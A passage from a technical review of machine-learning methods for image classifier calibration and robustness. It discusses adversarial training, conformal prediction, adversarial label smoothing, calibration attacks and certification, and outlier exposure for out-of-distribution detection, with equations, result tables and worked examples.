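| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

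These figures probably understate the downside of adversarial training, because many robust networks used extra training data and the ordinary ones mostly did not. The network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list trained with 300 million extra synthetic pictures and reached 93.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.7% under attack. The CIFAR-100 leader used 50 million synthetic pictures and reached 75.2% on clean pictures and 42.7% under attack. These networks date from 2023 and 2024, but the lists that Bunzel analysed in 2026 included no newer ones.

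### Larger prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In the simplest version, the developer runs the trained network on held-out labelled pictures and finds the probability threshold that the true class meets on 95% of them, with a small correction for the number of pictures. For a new picture, the set contains every class whose probability meets this threshold. If new pictures come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the sets reach the chosen rate even when the network is poor, although a poor network produces larger sets.

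Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95 of 100 pictures, so one class per picture is enough for 95% coverage. A robust network is right on all 70 easy pictures but only 15 of the 30 hard ones, for a total of 85. Its second choice is correct on the other 15. To cover the ten more pictures needed for 95% coverage, it must add its second choice on 20 hard pictures, which raises the average set size to 1.2. If its confidence doesn't show which pictures are hard, it must add a second class to about 67 pictures chosen at random, which raises the average to 1.67.

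Lower accuracy and worse ranking both enlarge the prediction sets. Uniform underconfidence has much less effect, because the threshold adapts to the held-out pictures. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports average set sizes of 1.03 on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100 for ordinary networks on clean pictures. It also reports that versions of adversarial training designed for more robustness made the sets larger.

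Under attack, a robust network may instead give smaller prediction sets than a clean-trained one. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues this from a theoretical model, but it compares upper bounds on the set sizes, which doesn't strictly settle which sets are smaller. An attack also breaks the coverage guarantee if the held-out pictures were clean.

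### Choosing the settings

The norm used to limit a perturbation determines how much small changes can add up. If all 3,072 weights in the linear example have the same size, a max-norm limit of 8/255 cuts the margin by 1.5, and confidence falls from 88% to 62%. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 cuts the margin by only 0.43, and confidence falls to 83%. This fits the smaller loss of accuracy in Bunzel's table. Someone who expects an attacker should choose the norm and limit that describe what the attacker can do. Someone who only wants better uncertainty estimates has no attacker to model, and can start with the 1% limit from deep ensembles and raise it only if validation results improve.

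More search steps find stronger perturbations but take more time. In ImageNet tests by Grabinski and colleagues, a 50-layer network trained with single-step perturbations was 53.8% accurate on clean images and 29.4% accurate under PGD. Two networks of the same architecture trained with several steps reached 62% to 64% on clean images and 35% to 42% under PGD, while the normally trained network reached 76.1% and 0%, respectively. Single-step training can also fail suddenly, when the network learns to resist only single-step perturbations.

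Including clean images in the training loss helps preserve accuracy and confidence on clean inputs. The basic min-max objective includes only perturbed images, deep ensembles weight the losses on clean and perturbed images equally, and TRADES uses labels only for the clean images. Some methods also soften the labels of perturbed images.

Training for too long also harms calibration on perturbed pictures. *Soften to Defend* found that the ECE on these pictures climbed steeply as adversarial training went on, even though calibration on clean pictures was good. Researchers often stop early to preserve robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, reports each run at the point where accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack was highest. This is reasonable for defence but ignores calibration. For uncertainty estimates, it is again better to stop where validation NLL after temperature scaling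 is lowest, measured on both clean and perturbed pictures if the network will be used on both.

A network can also look robust because it is so overconfident that gradient-based attacks fail. If the top logit exceeds all the others by 150, the probabilities of the other classes round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic and the gradient disappears, so a PGD attack has no direction to follow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that part of the apparent robustness of some adversarially trained networks came from this overconfidence. Fitting a temperature before the attack significantly reduced their measured robustness. This worked less well for extremely underconfident networks, because the search for a temperature between 0 and 1 often failed.

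The main failures leave different traces in the measurements:

| Measurement | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean confidence is far below accuracy, and the fitted temperature is below 1 | Perturbations or the TRADES penalty are too strong | Fit a temperature; then try a smaller limit or more clean data |
| Clean accuracy is lower and NLL is still higher than the baseline's after scaling | The network has lost useful features | A smaller limit, or training on clean data |
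| Accuracy is high against one-step attacks but near zero against many steps | Single-step training has failed | More search steps, or an earlier stopping point |
| PGD fails but the Square attack succeeds, or robustness drops after scaling | The gradients are uninformative | Test with AutoAttack after fitting a temperature |
| Loss on perturbed pictures falls in training but rises in validation | The network is memorising perturbed examples | An earlier stopping point |
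| Prediction sets grow at the same coverage | Accuracy or the ranking of doubtful pictures has worsened | Compare accuracy and the risk-coverage curve with the baseline's |

If no attacker is likely, strong adversarial training is hard to justify for its effect on confidence alone, because temperature scaling corrects average overconfidence with less computation. Training with small single-step perturbations is worth trying on simple tasks, provided that it still gives a lower NLL than standard training after temperature scaling is applied to both networks.

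## Training on adversarial examples with softened labels

Basic adversarial training keeps the one-hot label on every perturbed image, so it trains the network to be fully confident even where a tiny change can fool it. But this vulnerability could also be a sign that the network should be less confident there. For this reason, three methods soften the labels of images that are easy to perturb into another class, of the perturbed images themselves, or of artificial images that lie between classes. A fourth method searches for perturbations that damage calibration but trains on them with the original labels.

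### Smoothing labels by how easily a picture changes class

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, searched for the smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that changes the network's answer on each test image. They sorted the images by this length and split them into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and confidence were both lower for images that needed smaller perturbations, but confidence fell less than accuracy. ECE was close to zero for the images that needed the largest perturbations and generally rose as the required perturbation shrank, though on ImageNet the group that needed the smallest perturbations was fairly well calibrated.

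If a small perturbation changes the class a network predicts for an image, the image lies close to the boundary between two classes, and the network should be unsure about it. Qin and colleagues therefore give such images softer labels.

1. Train an ordinary network on clean data, and find the smallest class-changing perturbation for every training and validation picture.
2. Sort each set by the size of the perturbation, and split it into ten equal groups.
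3. Train a new network on the unperturbed training pictures, starting with one-hot labels.
4. After each pass, compare confidence with accuracy in each validation group, and adjust the labels of the matching training group.

Let $t_r$ be the target probability of the correct class in group $r$. The adjustment is

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r - \gamma\,(\text{conf}_r - \text{acc}_r),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size, such as 0.005. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. Suppose the group that is easiest to perturb has a confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 70% on validation pictures. Its target then falls from 100% to 99.925% after one pass, and would reach 92.5% after a hundred passes if the gap stayed the same. If the group became underconfident, its target would rise again, though never above 100%.

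Sorting the pictures by confidence would be simpler, but a network that has fitted its training pictures is almost 100% confident in all of them. But the search for perturbations takes a lot of computation, up to 1,500 gradient steps per picture, while a training run of 200 passes uses each picture 200 times.

The table gives ECEs without temperature scaling, except in the second row. The last two columns are averages over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

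| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Clean data, temperature scaled | 0.8% | 4.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Label smoothing, one strength | 1.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Smoothing by group | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Mixup, alpha 0.2 | 0.8% | 1.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

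Accuracy hardly changed. On ordinary images, plain label smoothing gave most of the improvement over clean-data training, and mixup did even better on CIFAR-100. Sorting the images made more difference on corrupted CIFAR-10.

The results under covariate shift are less impressive when compared with those of temperature scaling. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the network trained on clean images from 18.2% to 14.0%. Smoothing labels by group gave 14.2%, or 13.2% when Qin and colleagues repeated the search for perturbations during training. They did not report results for temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-10, where their method had its largest gain.

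Smoothing by group also distinguished unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones better than other soft labels did. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, AUROC was 88.5%, compared with 83.2% for ordinary label smoothing and 82.1% for mixup. Qin and colleagues give no figure for training on clean data, but Pinto and colleagues got 88.6% from a wide residual network trained that way on the same datasets. Smoothing by group may therefore only avoid the harm that soft labels usually do to the detection of unfamiliar pictures.

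### Later forms of adaptive smoothing

More recent methods choose the amount of smoothing without an adversarial attack. *FedLAS* (2026) uses the size of the network's internal features for an image as a sign of its confidence, and corrects both underconfidence and overconfidence. It reports lower ECE than recent competing methods at the same accuracy. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that learning a distribution over the network's weights, instead of a single set of weights, automatically has the effect of adaptive smoothing.

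Researchers disagree about which labels to soften in adversarial training. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues for smoothing labels in proportion to an example's difficulty. Removing hard examples is less practical, because the best cut-off depends on the dataset and the perturbation limit. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) instead smooths hard classes less than easy ones, with strengths of 0.05 and 0.35. This improved accuracy under attack on the hardest classes and slightly improved the average. Neither paper contradicts the finding that hard examples need softer labels for calibration, because both aim at accuracy under attack, where sharper labels may improve accuracy on weak classes.

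### Lowering the target as the perturbation grows

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) soften the labels of the perturbed pictures. They argue that ordinary adversarial training generalises poorly because it trains the network to be highly confident everywhere within the perturbation limit, which gives it no sensible pattern to continue beyond that limit. If confidence instead falls until every class has a probability of 10% at the limit, the network can keep predicting 10% for larger perturbations.

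For each picture, their method searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. With $K$ classes and a perturbation limit of $\epsilon$, the target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\Bigr)\right)^{\rho},$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, which makes the target fall very quickly. For a picture of a cat and ten classes, it changes as follows:

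| Perturbation, as a share of the limit | Target for cat | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 15.1% | 9.4% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Half of each batch stays clean and keeps its one-hot labels, so the network still learns to recognise cats.

In use, the system rejects any input it classifies with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues choose the threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean pictures pass. On SVHN the threshold was about 0.6, so the system would accept a digit classified with 97% confidence and reject a perturbed one at 25%. Rejection prevents many wrong answers without recovering the correct ones, so an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering may still succeed.

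The next table compares 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. Except in the first row, each figure is the error rate among the images that pass the threshold. For images under attack, each figure is based on the worst result for each image across several kinds of attack.

| | Clean data | Adversarial training, half clean | Adversarial training, all perturbed | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
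| Clean accuracy, no rejection | 91.7% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 89.9% |
| Error, clean pictures | 7.4% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Error, perturbations as in training | 100% | 62.7% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| Error, same type at twice the limit | 100% | 93.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Error, Euclidean length up to 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| Error, only a few pixels changed | 84.7% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 23.0% |
| Error, blur, noise and similar corruptions | 12.3% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 8.5% |

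Confidence-calibrated training avoided most of the loss of clean accuracy, and it was much better than ordinary adversarial training against types of perturbation not used in training. It was no better against the type used in training or a stronger version of it, except on SVHN, where its error was 39.1%, compared with 56.0% for the half-clean version of ordinary adversarial training.

The low error on corrupted pictures could partly come from rejecting more of them, since rejected pictures don't count toward the error. The results also depend heavily on how thoroughly the network is attacked. On the SVHN network, the best single attack gave an error of 23.6%, while the attacks combined gave 39.1%. The gap was much smaller for ordinary adversarial training, where one attack gave 52.1% and the combination gave 56.0%.

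A small example shows how softer targets can preserve accuracy. Suppose all inputs are either 0 or $\epsilon$, with dogs at 0 and cats at $\epsilon$, and 30% of the inputs are cats. An allowed perturbation can turn either input into the other, so ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to predict both labels with high confidence at both points. The network can do no better than predict "dog" every time, for an error of 30%. Confidence-calibrated training uses a uniform target for the perturbed inputs, which favours neither class, so the clean half of the batch determines the correct prediction at each point.

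The method does little for calibration on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues tested it with a smaller perturbation limit, which they had found better for calibration. Its ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.5% and 6.1% for the network trained on clean images. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that methods of this kind address overconfidence but neglect underconfidence.

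The same principle works with ordinary augmentation. Soft augmentation lowers the target confidence as it crops away more of a picture, and its designers found that this improved both accuracy and calibration. However, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel et al., 2025) reports that the benefit shrinks when training combines several kinds of augmentation.

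### Generating ambiguous pictures

A perturbed photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, so a soft label for it describes the network's weakness, not the picture. In *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019) instead generate pictures that are themselves ambiguous. Their generative model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and such codes back into realistic pictures.

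1. Train the generative model together with a small classifier that predicts the class from the latent code.
2. Start from the code of a real picture, such as a handwritten 0, and change it step by step until the small classifier assigns it to another class, such as 1.
3. Pick codes along this path and turn them into pictures.
4. Label each picture with the small classifier's probabilities for its code.
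5. Train the main network on batches of half real and half generated pictures.

The search does not limit the size of the change, because the model should produce a realistic picture from any code. The labels can also include classes other than the two at the ends of the path. In one example, a mixup blend of a 5 and a 2 looked like an 8. Mixup's label gave no probability to 8, but the small classifier's label would give it some.

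Patel and colleagues compared their method with mixup at an alpha of 0.1, using four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Their method had the lower calibration error throughout, measured as ECE with the same number of predictions in each bin. The largest reduction on CIFAR-100 was 5.9-fold.

Temperature scaling was a stronger baseline. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean pictures and then scaled was mostly better calibrated than one trained with the generated pictures alone, but combining the two methods worked best. On CIFAR-100, training with the generated pictures did about as well as scaling or better, by a factor of up to three. Scaling sometimes made calibration worse on CIFAR-100, perhaps because Patel and colleagues had only 1,000 validation pictures for fitting the temperature.

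They also varied the labels on the generated pictures. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with AUROC measured against SVHN:

| Training | DenseNet: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Wide ResNet: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 92.8% | 3.2% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 3.4% | 90.2% |
| Generated, soft labels | 94.5% | 1.4% | 92.5% | 95.8% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Generated, one-hot labels | 93.7% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 95.2% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
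| Generated, 10% for every class | 93.9% | 2.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 2.7% | 97.5% |
| More ambiguous pictures, soft labels | 95.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 2.1% | 98.3% |

One-hot labels gave the best calibration, so the soft labels can't be the main reason for the improvement. The one-hot versions of mixup that Wang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 also had low calibration errors after scaling. Soft labels did improve accuracy, and very ambiguous pictures or uniform labels improved recognition of unfamiliar pictures the most.

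The accuracy gains in this table are probably too large, because its clean-trained networks were trained without the usual random crops and flips. The clean-trained wide residual network reached only 91.6%, compared with the 96.1% that Pinto and colleagues got from training on clean data. With crops and flips added, training on generated images still gave better calibration than the rival methods.

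### Perturbations that target calibration

An attacker can distort a network's confidence without changing any predicted class, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised an ImageNet network's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% by changing each pixel by at most 2/255. After adversarial training, the ECE was 9.0% without an attack and at most 13.5% under an attack of the same size. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) found that such attacks work on convolutional networks and transformers, and that existing defences and corrections give limited protection.

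Emde and colleagues therefore calculate how much damage any perturbation of a given size could do. Their certificates apply to smoothed classifiers, which add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the network on each copy and average the predictions. Two similar pictures produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages cannot differ by much. Let $z$ be the average confidence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For any perturbation of Euclidean length up to $R$, the new confidence $z'$ satisfies

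$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) - R/\sigma\bigr) \le z' \le \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z) + R/\sigma\bigr).$$

With $z=0.9$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $R=0.25$, for example, confidence must stay between 78% and 96%.

The certified Brier score is the Brier score, computed only on the predicted class, when every right answer has the lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has the highest. Suppose the classifier makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and gets nine right. The score is 0.090 without an attack, and no perturbation within the limit can raise it above 0.135.

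This guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier's predictions on the test images, and only those whose class provably stays the same. It also has a small chance of failing, because the average comes from a finite number of noisy copies, typically 100,000. For ECE, the worst case depends on how confidences move between bins, so Emde and colleagues search for it numerically. The search may miss the worst combination, so the certified ECE is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

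Emde and colleagues' method, adversarial calibration training, searches for perturbations that maximise either the Brier score or the estimated worst-case ECE. It then minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed images with their one-hot labels. They used it to fine-tune networks that had already been adversarially trained. For each method, the table shows the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 of the best network among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of answers that are provably right under attack.

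| Perturbation length | Certified accuracy | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | Targeting the Brier score | Targeting ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

Ordinary further training produced most of the improvement, except for perturbations of length 1.0, or about 4.6 brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly. Targeting ECE clearly helped at that length, but the worst-case ECE was still 47%, far too high to rely on the confidences. On ImageNet, the gains were only one or two percentage points.

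*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) estimates an upper limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy under perturbation, without smoothing or retraining. For each confidence bin, it adds the measured gap, an allowance for chance, and the most that a perturbation should change the confidence, which is estimated from the gradient at each image. On eight medical image tasks with small vision transformers, the limit held for at least 90% of bins under several attacks. It held for far fewer bins on three tasks where the test data differed from the validation data.

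The limit fails in some bins because a gradient describes only very small changes accurately, so the limit is not a strict guarantee. It is also loose, differing from the measured calibration error by 32 to 50 percentage points on average for the two smallest transformers.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Accuracy | Where its designers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing by group | A perturbation search for every training and validation picture | About the same as clean-data training | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and corrupted versions |
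| Confidence-calibrated training | An attack on half of each batch, and a way to handle rejected inputs | 1.8 points below clean-data training on CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits, SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
| Generated ambiguous pictures | A good generative model of the training data | Higher than clean-data training | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN |
| Adversarial calibration training | An adversarially trained, smoothed classifier, with many noisy copies per prediction | Certified accuracy largely preserved | Clothing pictures, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |

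Of the four groups, only Qin and colleagues tested another group's method, so small differences between the papers' results mean little. Most of the evidence comes from small images, and a generative model that works on CIFAR-10 may be hard to train for chest X-rays.

If attackers are unlikely, a developer should fit a temperature first and try smoothing labels by group only if calibration on shifted pictures is still poor. If attackers are likely and the system can decline to answer, confidence-calibrated training is the better choice, but the developer needs to count how many legitimate blurred or noisy pictures the system rejects. Certification is worth the computation only when the certified limit is low enough to affect a decision, which is currently the case only for very small perturbations.

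## Training on auxiliary out-of-distribution data

Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain about pictures from outside the known classes. This can greatly improve how well the network detects unfamiliar inputs, but the gain depends on which outliers the developer collects and can disappear when an unfamiliar class closely resembles a known one.

### The loss and the training loop

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled pictures and add a second term for the outliers. For a labelled picture $x$ of class $y$, an outlier $x'$ and $K$ classes, the loss is

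$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right).$$

The term in brackets is the cross-entropy against a uniform label, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose the outlier is a circuit board, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01. The outlier loss is $-(\ln 0.91 + 9\ln 0.01)/10 = 4.15$. Its minimum is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, when every class has a probability of 0.1. The gradient with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 0.1, which is 0.81 for truck and −0.09 for each other class. Training therefore lowers the truck logit and raises the other nine, each by a ninth as much.

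The loss depends on all ten probabilities. If the network assigns 50% to truck, 49% to ship and 0.125% to each of the other eight classes, its confidence is only 50%, but the loss is 5.49, higher than in the first example.

A training run for a CIFAR network typically goes as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Draw a batch of 128 labelled pictures and a batch of 256 outliers.
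3. Run both batches through the network. Compute the cross-entropy on the labelled pictures and the uniform-label loss on the outliers.
4. Add the two averages, with the outlier term multiplied by $\lambda$, and update the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for about ten passes through the labelled data, at a low learning rate such as 0.001.

Nothing changes in use. The system still rejects any input with confidence below a threshold.

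### Results on images and text

Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers from the web-scraped 80 Million Tiny Images dataset for networks trained on SVHN and the CIFAR datasets. For networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They removed every outlier that also appears in CIFAR, and all images from the standard thousand ImageNet classes, so that the networks would not train on their test images.

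Removing copies of the CIFAR pictures may still leave other photographs of cats among the outliers, and training on them would then make the network less confident when it classifies cats. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) therefore drop all pictures whose labels match a known class. Researchers have also had to replace 80 Million Tiny Images because it contains offensive and prejudiced pictures. In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) instead use a cleaned subset of 300,000 pictures.

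The table shows results before and after fine-tuning with outliers, using confidence as the score. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD.

| Training set | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | FPR95, before | FPR95, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
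| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Each figure averages ten runs and eight or nine sets of unfamiliar pictures, and the gains differed widely between sets. For the CIFAR-100 network, AUROC rose from 64.7% to 95.7% on random noise but only from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10. For the Places365 network, it rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 kinds of scene missing from the training set. The method did help the CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 pictures, raising AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%.

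The outlier loss can also replace confidence as the score at test time, where a low loss marks an input as unfamiliar. This further raised AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only from 97.8% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10.

The method also works for text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small networks to sort newsgroup posts by topic, questions by type and film reviews by sentiment, using Wikipedia sentences as outliers. AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for the posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% for the questions and from 61.6% to 89.3% for the reviews.

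Training on outliers can also help networks that estimate how probable an image is. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10, tended to assign higher probability to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting SVHN was 15.8%. Fine-tuning it with a loss that ranks CIFAR-10 images above outliers raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

### Calibration when some inputs are unfamiliar

Hendrycks and colleagues also report better calibration, but they measured it on a mixture of familiar and OOD pictures. They fitted a temperature to each network on held-out familiar pictures and counted every prediction on an OOD picture as wrong. The table gives ECE with about 100 predictions per bin.

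| Training set | Temperature scaling | Outlier exposure and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.0% | 4.8% |

These gains don't necessarily mean better calibration on familiar pictures. Suppose a test set has 500 familiar pictures and 100 OOD ones. A clean-trained network has 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on the familiar pictures, and 75% confidence on the OOD ones. It is perfectly calibrated on the familiar pictures, but its ECE on the mixture is 12.5%. If outlier exposure cuts confidence on the OOD pictures to 20% and changes nothing else, ECE falls to 3.3%. If it also makes the network underconfident by five points on familiar pictures, ECE is 7.5%, which is still lower than 12.5% even though calibration on familiar pictures has worsened.

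The result also depends on the share of OOD pictures in the test. The SVHN result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of equal numbers of familiar and OOD pictures. With ten classes, confidence never drops below 10%, so if half the pictures were OOD, they would normally add at least 5 percentage points to the ECE, more than the reported total of 2.4%. That figure fits better with the paper's other tests, which use one OOD picture for every five familiar ones.

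Hendrycks and colleagues remove the 10% floor on confidence by rescaling the confidence $c$ to $(c-1/K)/(1-1/K)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This lowered the ECE for CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.1%. But the rescaling also reduces a confidence of 60% to 56%, so a network that is calibrated on familiar pictures would become underconfident on them.

### A uniform target, an energy margin or an extra class

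Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, train a different quantity on the outliers. The energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_k),$$

and familiar inputs should have lower energy. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, while energy depends on it. For example, logits of 10 for truck and 0 for the other classes give the same probabilities as logits of 15 and 5, but the energies are −10 and −15. In one case from the paper, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had confidences of 100% and 99%, while their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

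Energy can serve as a score for any trained classifier. It can also be part of the training loss, which then penalises familiar pictures with energy above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2 + \max\bigl(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x')\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Familiar pictures should have lower energy, so $m_{\text{in}}$ must be the lower margin, but the ranges printed in the paper are swapped. With $m_{\text{out}}=-5$, an outlier with an energy of −7.1 adds about 4.4 to the bracket, and one above −5 adds nothing.

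Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same wide residual networks with each loss, using the same outliers. They define FPR95 as the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with those from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, confidence | 90.9% | 51.0% | 75.5% | 80.4% |
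| Clean data, energy | 91.9% | 33.0% | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| Uniform target, confidence | 98.3% | 8.5% | 85.2% | 58.1% |
| Energy margin, energy | 98.9% | 3.3% | 88.5% | 47.6% |

The last two rows differ in both loss and score, so the table does not show how much each contributes to the difference in results. Wang, Fang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the energy margin, with an FPR95 of 36.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.1% for the uniform target.

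Training with an energy margin can leave the network's predicted probabilities overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. If an out-of-distribution image of a circuit board gets a logit of 4.9 for truck and −5 for every other class, its energy is −4.9, so with $m_{\text{out}}=-5$ the energy loss on that image is zero. But the network still assigns truck a probability of 99.95%. A system that uses these probabilities therefore has to check the energy as well, whereas training with a uniform target lowers the confidence directly.

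A third option is to add an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less competitive than a uniform target. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the CIFAR-100 result depends on which score is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. With two of the three scores tested, the extra class matched the uniform target's average AUROC of 90.2%. With the third, it averaged 88.5%, doing better on house numbers (97.2% against 89.6%) and much worse on CIFAR-10 pictures (61.0% against 75.5%).

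*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) found a large advantage for the extra class on a more practical task, recognising diseases on apple leaves. The training set had 8,527 pictures in five classes, and the network was an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. All three outlier methods used the same 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O. The last three columns give AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar picture.

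| Training | Accuracy, averaged over classes | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, confidence | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Uniform target | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margin | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound because it needs labelled outliers, but the uniform target and the energy margin need them too, so the comparison is fairer than that suggests. A bigger difference is that the extra-class network started again from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier. The extra-class network also used yes-or-no outputs. Its near-perfect scores may therefore be partly due to the training procedure. Telling apple leaves from cars is also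 not hard for a network that trains on both leaves and outliers.

The evidence does not favour one target for every task. A uniform target suits a system that uses the probabilities directly. If the system only needs to reject unfamiliar inputs, an energy margin or an extra class is worth comparing with the uniform target.

### Controlling confidence on familiar pictures

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change the outlier term and add a penalty on familiar pictures:

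$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda_1\bigl(A-\bar{c}\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{K}-p_k(x')\right|.$$

Here $A$ is the network's training accuracy, measured before fine-tuning, and $\bar{c}$ is its average confidence on familiar pictures. Maroñas and colleagues added nearly the same squared penalty to mixup. When the training set includes outliers, the penalty helps keep confidence on familiar pictures from falling along with confidence on the outliers.

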